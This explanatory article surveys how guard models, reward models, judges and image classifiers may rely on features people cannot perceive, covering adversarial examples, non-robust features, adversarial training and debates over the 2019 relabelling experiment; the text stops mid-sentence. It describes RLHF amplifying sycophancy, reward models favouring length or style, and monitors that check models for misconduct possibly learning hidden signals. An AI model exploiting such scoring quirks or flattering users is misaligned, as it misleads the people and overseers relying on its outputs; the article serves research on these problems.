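# How much safety classifiers and reward models rely on features humans cannot perceive

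## Classifiers, reward models and the signals people can and cannot perceive

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts text or images into acceptable and unacceptable. A reward model gives a response a numerical score for quality. AI developers use both in place of human judgement because people cannot read every message a chatbot receives or grade every response it produces in training. Developers collect a limited number of human verdicts and train a model on them to predict the verdicts people would give in new cases.

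A model can learn to reproduce people's verdicts without using the features they based them on. If dangerous requests in the training data often contain the word "kill", then the word predicts the verdict and the model can use it. It can also use patterns that no person has noticed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains why this happens in image recognition. Developers usually train a classifier for accuracy alone, so training favors a tail or a pair of ears no more than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. The paper defines a *feature* as any function that turns an input into a number, which includes both how furry an image looks and faint regularities in its pixels that have no name.

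Researchers have not fully measured how much safety classifiers and reward models rely on features humans cannot perceive. The answer also depends on how "imperceptible" and "rely" are defined.

### Guard models

A guard model is a safety classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless, usually so that a chatbot's operator can block the harmful ones. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces one such model, these external classifiers are becoming a standard part of deploying language models.

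Many guard models are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples. For each example, the model outputs a probability for every possible label, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct label slightly more probable. The labels don't include the reason an example is harmful or harmless, so the model can reduce its error by using any pattern that separates the two groups.

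In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) assembled 86,759 items to train a guard model of the same name. Of these, 48,783 were prompts alone and the rest were prompts with a response. The labels record whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Many of the labels came from the language model GPT-4, which labelled the synthetic responses. When the researchers had people check 500 of its labels, the people's majority vote matched GPT-4 on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal. Human annotators also disagreed with one another. Three people labelled each item in the separate test set, and their agreement on response harm was 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement.

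Some developers design training data to keep a guard model from relying on the wrong words. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, partly human-annotated and partly synthetic. It includes pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model does not treat the word "make" as a sign of danger. This helps with the cues that the developers thought of. The model's verdicts also depend on the mix of safe and unsafe examples. When the team doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, starting from equal numbers, the resulting model classified some borderline texts as safe that it had previously classified as unsafe.

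### Reward models, policies and judges

The quality of a response is harder to capture in a yes or a no. Developers therefore show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. A reward model turns many such choices into a score r for each response, using a formula that statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1, the gap is 1. Since sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. A gap of 3 would give a 95% chance, and a gap of 0 would give 50%.

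Training compares the prediction with the choice the person made. The loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the training step raises B's score and lowers A's, changing both by more than if the person had chosen A. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on score differences, and that a raw score has no absolute meaning. Scores of 12 and 11 would have given the same prediction as 2 and 1.

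The method has changed little in recent years. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so the data are fairly noisy. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses the same formula, with a 72-billion-parameter language model and a single linear layer on top that outputs the score.

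Many different reward functions can fit the same preference pairs, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution*, and more data of the same kind may not settle which one is right. If the longer response in every pair is also the more complete one, a model that rewards length and a model that rewards completeness will have the same loss.

The scores then serve to train another model, which researchers call the *policy*. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable. To keep the policy from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the quantity that training maximises as

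average score − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly training pushes for reward. In the ideal solution, each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1, if two responses start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the odds become about 73 to 27 in favor of the higher-scoring one. Developers can also skip the training and use *best-of-N*, which means drawing N responses from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score.

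A *judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to assess outputs. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes judges that grade one response at a time, judges that choose between two, and judges that rank a list. Some judges use a rubric. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the sum of all positive weights. For example, if a rubric lists two desirable properties worth 5 and 3 points and a fault worth −2, a response with the first property and the fault earns (5 − 2) / 8, or 0.375.

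Judges and reward models grew out of separate lines of research that use different vocabularies. Gehrmann (2025) argues in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that reward models and text evaluation metrics do much the same job and are both susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

The suspicion that classifiers use signals people cannot perceive comes from image recognition. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a change a person would hardly notice could cause a network to misclassify an image. The same change could also cause a second network, trained on different data, to misclassify it, so the error was probably not a quirk of one network. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, but so slightly that people would ignore the change.

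In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a network's classification of a photograph by altering each pixel value by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. They argue that because an image consists of many numbers, shifting each one slightly in the direction that favours the wrong label can have a large total effect on the network's output.

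The usual defence is *adversarial training*, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in the form that researchers still use:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part of the formula takes an input x with the correct label y and finds the change δ, from the set S of permitted changes, that makes the model's error L as large as possible. The outer part chooses the model's parameters θ to make this worst-case error, averaged over the data (the E in the formula), as small as possible. In practice, the procedure alternates between attacking the current model and training it on the attacked inputs.

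Researchers measure the result as *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted change an attack can find. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained reached 46% against a strong attack. That was good for 2017, which gives an idea of how hard the problem was.

Which features adversarial training discourages depends on S, the set of permitted changes. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture images that look alike to people, and they approximated this by letting each pixel value move by a small fixed amount. With this S, adversarial training discourages a network from using *non-robust features*, which predict the label in ordinary data but can be reversed by a small permitted change. Text has no equally natural choice of S, because an edit as small as deleting the word "not"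 can turn a harmless sentence into a dangerous one.

### Endorsed, unendorsed and imperceptible signals

Some of the signals a model uses are *endorsed*, meaning that people would give them as reasons themselves. For example, a response that contains working instructions for a bomb is harmful because of the instructions, so a guard model that responds to them is doing what its developers hoped.

An *unendorsed* signal is one that people can see but would reject as a reason. For guard models, the obvious example is single words. Rao and colleagues use "How to kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a computer program, to illustrate how a chatbot can refuse too much. *HaloGuard 1.0* argues that a guard model that relies too heavily on keywords will catch many unsafe prompts but also turn away people with legitimate questions. For reward models and judges, the standard example is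 length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for longer text in the cheap ones and none in the most capable ones. Writing style can be another unendorsed signal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are sensitive to the style of particular families of language models, so a policy from a favoured family may get higher scores whatever the quality of its responses.

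An *imperceptible* signal is a predictive pattern that people do not detect, or cannot connect to the label, even when they look at the input. In an image, a pixel can change by less than the eye can resolve. In text, readers can see every character, apart from those that do not display, but they can still miss the link between a pattern and the label. Suppose the responses people prefer contain the word "however" three times per thousand words, and the responses they reject contain it twice. Nobody comparing two responses would notice the difference, but a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs could use it.

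Whether a signal in text is imperceptible therefore depends partly on the readers. The direct test is to give people the texts and see whether they can predict the label. A pattern isn't imperceptible just because nobody has mentioned it so far. An imperceptible signal can also become visible once someone publishes a count of the word, because readers then know what to look for, though they will probably not endorse the signal.

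A feature can be a legitimate basis for a classification even if people cannot perceive it. For example, a watermark is a pattern, invisible to the eye, that the maker of an image generator builds into its output. Most people would accept it as a good reason to call an image AI-made once they knew its cause.

### What "reliance" can mean

Researchers who say a model relies on a signal may mean any of three quantities, and one can be large even if another is not.

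*Predictiveness* is how well a signal predicts the label in the data. Ilyas and colleagues measure it as the average product of the feature and the label, with the label coded as +1 or −1. This is a property of the data, so a particular model may not use a highly predictive signal, for instance because it can already predict the label from another signal.

Another is *sensitivity*, which is how far the model's score moves when only that signal changes. Measuring it takes a controlled edit, and it is hard to edit one signal without changing others. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated the difficulty with a signal that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They put typos into the reviews that did and left the others alone. In a comparison of average scores, the reward model then appeared to penalize opening vowels, but it was reacting to the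 typos. Having GPT-4o rewrite each review with a different opening did not fix the problem, because GPT-4o also corrected the typos. So they had every review rewritten twice, changing the opening and then changing it back, and compared the two rewrites. Both were free of typos, and the apparent effect fell to nearly zero.

Some audits estimate reliance statistically instead of making edits. Lamparth and colleagues define *linear reliance* as the weights that best reproduce a reward model's scores from a chosen list of features, such as length and politeness. They point out that the result depends on the responses in the audit as well as on the reward model, so the same model can have a different linear reliance on length when the responses come from a different source. Both approaches are hard to apply to an imperceptible signal, because a researcher has to know what the signal is before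 editing it or putting it on the list.

The remaining quantity is *drift*, which is how much more often a policy shows the signal after training on the score. Shapira and colleagues show that, in the idealised case, the change in how often a behaviour occurs exactly equals the covariance, across the starting model's responses, between the behaviour and e^(βr), divided by the average of e^(βr). Drift therefore depends on the starting model as well as on the reward model's sensitivity to the signal. For example, suppose a reward model gives one extra point to any response that agrees with a user's false belief, and β is 1. With this reward model, a starting model that agrees 20% of the time will end up agreeing about 40% of the time, while one that agrees 0.1% of the time will end up at about 0.27%.

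Their experiments support the predicted direction of the effect. They took a set of questions in which the user states a false belief and, for each one, had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

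Outside the idealised case, it is harder to predict from a score how a trained policy will turn out. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this about their own sensitivity measurements. Plesner and colleagues found something similar when they measured how often judges' verdicts matched those of stronger reference models. On one set of medical questions, a policy trained with Grok 4.20 as its judge scored 0.46 and one trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37, even though GPT oss 20B agreed with the reference models more often.

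Suppressing one signal can also push a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model, with a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. This did not happen in training without the penalty. The researchers recommend checking the trained policy's own responses for length, confidence and sycophancy. Those checks would have revealed the problem in this case, but they only cover signals that somebody has thought to measure.

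## Training on images that look mislabelled: the 2019 experiment

Researchers can show that a classifier can use a signal without knowing what the signal is. Ilyas and colleagues did this by training an image classifier on photographs that looked mislabelled, such as cats labelled "deer" and dogs labelled "frog". The only trace of a deer in a cat picture was a change to the pixels too small for people to notice. When tested on ordinary photographs, the classifier labelled 43.7% correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

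### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions behind the experiment cover the simplest case, in which each input x has a label y of +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature f to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, because otherwise a feature could seem more useful just by producing larger numbers.

They call a feature *ρ-useful*, for some ρ greater than 0, if

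E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The left-hand side, the feature's usefulness, is its predictiveness: the average product of feature and label.

A feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ greater than 0, if it stays useful when an attacker may alter each input:

E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, like S in adversarial training, and the attacker picks the change that most reduces the feature's usefulness.

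A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but the attacker can push its usefulness below 0.

These definitions account for human perception only through Δ, the set of changes an attacker may make. If people don't notice those changes, they won't notice an attacker reversing a non-robust feature, but they may still be able to see the feature itself. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

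A feature that is useful on average can still mislead on particular images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered photographs. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10% of the photographs, and the reverse was true on 4.3%. When the researchers filtered the fine detail out of the photographs in that 4.3%, the ordinary network got up to 32% of them right.

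Ordinary training does not distinguish robust from non-robust features, and the formula for the loss shows why. Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w_f, adds up the results and a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss for training it is

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f f(x)) ] = −b E[y] − Σ w_f E[ y · f(x) ]

On the right-hand side, each feature appears only as its weight times its usefulness. Furriness and a faint regularity in the pixels therefore lower the loss equally if they are equally useful, even if a small change to the image could reverse the regularity but not the furriness. The losses developers use in practice are more complicated, but they don't depend on how easily a feature can be reversed either. The loss in adversarial training does, because it is computed on attacked inputs. A classifier that relied only on a non-robust feature would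 then have a higher loss than one that used no features.

### A worked example

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) devised an artificial classification task that makes the conflict between robustness and accuracy easy to calculate. Each input is a list of numbers. One is a strong feature, which equals the label y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The others are weak features, say 10,000 of them, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1.

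The sign of a single weak number matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03y and shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on this average more than on the strong feature.

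Now an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 against the label. The mean of each weak number goes from 0.03y to −0.03y, which puts their average three standard deviations on the wrong side, so it is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature moves from 1 to 0.94, for example, but keeps its sign, so it is still right 95% of the time. Under the definitions, the average's usefulness falls from about 0.95 to about −0.95, while the strong feature's falls from 0.90 to 0.84.

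Nobody reading the list would notice the attack, because it shifts each weak number by only 0.06, while random variation in each is around 1. The attack works because it shifts all 10,000 weak numbers in the same direction.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces a trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy on these data. If a classifier errs on a share δ of ordinary inputs, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one that is right on 96% has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy on both measures. More training data would not raise the limit, because it holds even for a classifier built with perfect knowledge of the data's distribution.

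When the weak numbers are slightly stronger, with a mean of 0.04y, ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier an accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training gives it 95% on both.

The attacker in this example can make a large total change because the limit applies to each number separately. Shifting each of 10,000 numbers by 0.06 produces a straight-line distance of 6, which is the distance between the centres of the two classes in the weak numbers. In their experiments with photographs, Ilyas and colleagues limited the straight-line distance itself.

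### Building the robust and non-robust datasets

Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete the non-robust ones, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks instead. They assumed that an adversarially trained network relies mainly on robust features. Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of animals in nine groups.

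To build the robust dataset, the researchers trained a network adversarially and used its second-to-last layer, which holds the numbers from which the network computes its answer. For each training image, say a frog, they picked another at random, say a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels step by step until the numbers in that layer were close to those for the frog, and labelled the result "frog". Features that the network doesn't use should stay as they were in the truck. Because the starting image was chosen at random, those features have no connection with the label, so a new classifier can't learn to predict the label from them.

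The non-robust dataset came from the same procedure, but with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The researchers then trained new classifiers on both datasets in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, distance 0.25 | Robust accuracy, distance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
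| Original | adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust dataset | ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust dataset | ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The distances are for pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 0.5, spread evenly across them, changes each one by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 steps between black and full brightness.

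Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a classifier that withstood many attacks, although nothing in the training method encouraged this. The data must therefore be part of the reason ordinary classifiers are so easy to fool. But the classifier was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network used to build the dataset. The researchers attributed the gap partly to weaker performance on new images of any kind and partly to differences between the rebuilt images and ordinary photographs.

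Images in the non-robust dataset mostly look like the picture they started from, so a picture of a truck may be labelled "frog". Yet a classifier trained on them reached 87.7% accuracy. This suggests that signals people would miss can be enough for classification. However, the procedure does not limit how much the pixel values may change, so the truck picture could contain some visible traces of a frog.

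### The relabelled images

The main experiment uses only small changes. Ilyas and colleagues went through the following steps:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. They gave each training image a target class. In the random version, they drew the target from all classes with equal probability. In the fixed version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat became a deer and every dog a frog.
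3. They altered each image in 100 small steps to make the network classify it as the target, without moving it further than a distance of 0.5 from the original (3 for the larger Restricted ImageNet photographs).
4. They replaced the true label with the target.
5. They trained a new classifier on the altered images and their new labels, and tested it on the original test images with the true labels.

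| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because the dataset's classes are all the same size. In Restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the adversarial changes must contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs, because the new classifier's test accuracy was far better than guessing. If the changes only exploited flaws in the original network, such as a pattern it responds to by accident, the new classifier would have learned to look for that pattern. Since the pattern would not help predict the class of an ordinary photograph, test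 accuracy would have been no better than guessing.

The result with random targets could also be partly due to visible features. For example, a visible, robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to shift it by 0.1. With random targets, half of the cats keep the label "cat" and the other half are relabelled "dog", so before the attack the feature is unrelated to the new labels. The attack raises the feature to 1.1 in cats labelled "cat" and lowers it to 0.9 in cats labelled "dog". It shifts the feature in the dogs the same way, which creates a weak positive correlation of about 0.1 with the new labels. A classifier could learn this correlation and do fairly well on ordinary photographs by using a visible feature. Gabriel Goh, commenting on the paper, found that some of the accuracy comes from this kind of leakage.

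With fixed targets, leakage can't raise accuracy. Every cat image is labelled "dog", but its value for the feature is still 0.9, so a classifier that learned the feature would call ordinary cats dogs and score worse than chance. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, even though it is lower.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this by also scoring the fixed-target classifier against shifted labels, so that calling a cat a deer counted as correct. It matched 16.2% of the shifted labels and 43.7% of the true ones. When they built the fixed-target images with an adversarially trained network instead, a classifier trained on them matched 65.5% of the shifted labels and only 5.8% of the true ones. Small changes can't easily reverse the features that an adversarially trained network uses, so the new classifier could learn little from the images except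 to call cats "deer".

The fixed-target result also addresses a concern about the definitions. A feature could count as useful and non-robust merely because it combines a useful robust signal with a useless fragile one. An attack would flip only the fragile signal, and a classifier trained on the fixed-target images would learn to associate the robust signal with the wrong class. It would then do badly on ordinary photographs, but the classifier in the experiment did not.

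The attack pushed the non-robust features as far towards the target as the limit allowed, so they were probably stronger in the altered images than they are in ordinary photographs. A classifier's preference for them in the altered images may not carry over to ordinary photographs. Engstrom and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence when they say the experiment shows that classifiers can prefer non-robust features to robust ones in natural settings.

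The 43.7% figure measures how well a classifier can do with non-robust features when the robust ones are misleading. It is evidence of how predictive those features are, but it is not the share of an ordinary classifier's performance that depends on signals people can't perceive. A classifier can need non-robust features much less than this suggests. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network made little use of them and still reached 90.8% accuracy, only 4.5 percentage points below the ordinary network.

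The random-target result also holds for medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of medical images and got accuracy well above chance on all of them. On one set, accuracy was 59%, compared with 11% for guessing.

### Why adversarial examples transfer

Non-robust features would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. If they are patterns in the data, independently trained networks are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a change that reverses a pattern will affect every network that uses it. Tsipras and colleagues had already suggested this based on their artificial task, in which every highly accurate classifier has to use the weak numbers.

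Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training five types of network on the fixed-target images made with the ResNet-50. They reasoned that a type of network that learns well from these images must be picking up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. Ordinary networks of that type should then also be easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The results matched this prediction, though five types are not many. Another commenter, Preetum Nakkiran, designed adversarial examples that do not transfer. Engstrom and colleagues point out that classifiers could not learn anything useful from those examples, as we would expect if the explanation is right.

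Shared non-robust features probably don't fully explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that examples made with adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made with ordinary networks, even though adversarially trained networks use fewer non-robust features. Examples made with adversarially trained networks reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to 27% on average, compared with 33% for examples made with ordinary networks. The difference was larger when the targets were other adversarially trained networks, at 13% compared with 48%.

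### Two overlapping clouds of data

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which they can calculate the vulnerability exactly. The inputs of the two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier predicts the class from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. When the directions vary independently, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

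For example, let a wide direction have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and a narrow direction a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0004. The weights are then 1 and 250. An input at the centre of the positive class gets 1 point from the wide direction and 25 from the narrow one, for a total of 26. If an attacker moves the input by 0.2 along the narrow direction, the total falls to −24 and the classifier gives the wrong answer. The same move along the wide direction would lower the total by only 0.2.

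The classifier is vulnerable because it measures distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction, while the attacker's limit is the same in every direction. In the narrow direction, a shift of 0.2 is ten standard deviations. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, the attacker gains least when the spread is equal in every direction. Adversarial training leaves the classifier's estimate of the centres unchanged but makes its estimate of the spread more even, so the narrow direction counts for less.

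Making a classifier robust usually reduces its accuracy somewhat, but not always. In one case, a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still finds a non-robust one.

### Explanations that are faithful and make sense to people

Ilyas and colleagues argue from these results that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, its explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes what produced the model's output. A faithful explanation would have to include patterns that make no sense to the reader, and one that included only tails and ears would leave out part of what the model used. Some methods make explanations more readable by building in assumptions about what they should look like. The researchers think these methods hide features the model uses, and that developers who want understandable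 explanations have to change the training instead.

Mouton and colleagues mapped which pixels in a kidney scan most affected the output of two networks, one trained adversarially and one trained normally. The adversarially trained network's map highlighted relevant anatomy and changed little when they altered the scan slightly. The normally trained network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly.

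The conclusion rests on argument, since Ilyas and colleagues did not test any explanations. It also holds only while the patterns remain meaningless to people. If someone discovers that a pattern is a watermark, for instance, an explanation that mentions it is both faithful and easy to understand, even though nobody can see the watermark in the image.

Researchers still have no settled way to tell whether an explanation of a language model's output is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without capturing the computations that influenced the output. Researchers rely on indirect tests, and the results can differ between tasks and models.

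### Text, reward models and monitors

Part of the argument also applies to guard models and reward models, since they can use any pattern that predicts human verdicts. But the experiment mainly found that certain image datasets contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice. It does not show whether datasets of prompts and responses contain such patterns, or how predictive they would be.

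Repeating the experiment with text would be difficult. It needs changes that alter a model's answer without people noticing, but two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, as *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples* (2024) points out. A looser requirement is that the meaning stays the same, but edits often fail to meet it. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021), a survey, cites evidence that many supposedly harmless edits change the correct label or leave human raters disagreeing about it. If an edit makes a harmless request look dangerous to people, a classifier that learns from it may be using a feature they can see.

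Some language researchers assume that the distinction between robust and non-robust features applies to text. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) adds a layer to the language model BERT to filter out non-robust features. This raised accuracy on adversarial texts from 2.7% to 37.1%. However, the attack replaced words with similar ones, so the result shows that BERT depended on particular words, which people can read, but not that it used features people cannot perceive.

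Nearly everyone agrees on whether a photograph shows a frog, so the researchers could be sure that the visible content contradicted the new label. But reward models judge which of two responses is better, and people often disagree about that, so it is harder to tell whether a hidden pattern is misleading the model or reflects real quality. The experiment also did not test for drift, because nobody trained a policy to earn high scores from the image classifier.

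Similar limits apply to monitors, models that check another model's actions or reasoning for signs of misconduct. A monitor trained on labelled examples may pick up hidden signals, as the image classifiers did, if the examples contain them. Other monitors are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. They were not trained on labels for the task, so the account of how ordinary training selects features does not apply to them directly.

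## Whether the hidden signals are real, and whether they are hidden

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from the relabelled photographs that adversarial changes contain real information about the new label and that people do not perceive it. Other researchers have disputed both claims. If the changes only exploit faults in one trained network, they are poor evidence of what classifiers in general learn from data. If people can recognise the patterns, a classifier that uses them isn't relying on a hidden signal.

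### Adversarial examples with nothing to learn from

An ordinary attack alters an image in small steps, each of which makes the attacked network more confident in the wrong class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, added a requirement. Each step also had to keep ten other networks on the right answer. These had the same design and training images as the attacked network but started from different random settings. The attack therefore reduces the sum

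L(f, x, target class) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

where f is the attacked network and f₁ to f₁₀ are the others.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but caused the same error in a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary attacks of the same size, the rates were 99.6% and 52.1%.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target version of the relabelling experiment. A classifier trained on ordinary adversarial images got 23.7% of normal test images right. One trained on the non-transferable images got 2.5% right, below the 10% expected from guessing, and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time. It had learned, for example, to label anything that looks like a cat as a deer. The changes to these images contained nothing that helped it classify normal images.

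Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant only that useful features cause some adversarial examples, not all of them. They argued that fixing the faults in networks would therefore not remove all of the vulnerability.

A classifier can be fragile even when its training data contain no fragile patterns. Nakkiran made a set of all-black and all-white images with a little noise in each pixel and gave one in ten the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the training images, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels. Human preference data also contain many disputed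 labels, and a reward model that fits them too closely might become fragile in the same way, without using any hidden signal.

Nakkiran also considers the 2019 definition of a non-robust feature empty. For any robust feature, one can write down a function that equals it on every image in the data but takes the opposite value at a point very close to each image. This function meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, but its existence reveals nothing about the data. Evidence that non-robust features are real therefore has to come from experiments.

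### How much of the accuracy came from visible features

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much visible features had leaked into the random-target images. Goh used ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each feature is a weighted sum of the pixels, so Goh could calculate exactly how much a small change to the pixels can alter its value.

Goh trained a new classifier on the random-target images using only these ten features, and it got 23.5% of ordinary test images right. This is a lower limit on the leakage, since more complicated robust features could have leaked too. The same procedure on the fixed-target images gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Goh therefore found no leakage there and thought it plausible that non-robust features account for most of the accuracy.

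Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the 2019 result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so the leak is a larger share of the result than in Goh's comparison.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images with entirely wrong labels, and the model still generalised to the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues explain how this can happen. A mediocre model may treat a green background as a sign of a frog and so label a horse on grass "frog", and a second model trained on that error learns to connect green with frogs. Anyone can see a green background, so success with mislabelled pictures does not prove that a signal is hidden. The fixed-target images avoid this problem because their labels depend only on the true class, not on a model's mistakes.

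### Features that help only with labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a real feature should be useful for more than predicting labels. They trained networks in four ways on robust and non-robust datasets made with the 2019 paper's method. One way was ordinary training with labels. In the other three, which used no labels, the network learned to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, to fill in missing patches, or to remove added noise. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned and tested it on ordinary images.

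Each dataset's score is its worst result across the four methods. To make the methods comparable, each result is the method's accuracy divided by the accuracy it reached when trained on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the robust dataset scored 0.79 and the non-robust dataset 0.31, even though the non-robust one works well for training with labels. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways.

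Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone plants in training data to trigger a particular label.

This makes the features less interesting as descriptions of frogs and trucks, but it doesn't make classifiers less likely to use them. Guard models and reward models learn from human verdicts, so they can pick up a pattern that helps only in predicting verdicts. A low score also doesn't prove that a pattern is uninformative. A network that learns to fill in missing patches gains little from very faint patterns, so it may ignore them.

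### Separating faults from features of the data

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, devised a way to estimate how many adversarial examples exploit faults and how many exploit features. They call examples that do not use predictive features of the data *adversarial bugs*.

Their method relies on the observation that networks of the same design, trained on the same data from different random starts, usually end up classifying images in much the same way. For each attacked network they trained four such copies and averaged their outputs. They then calculated

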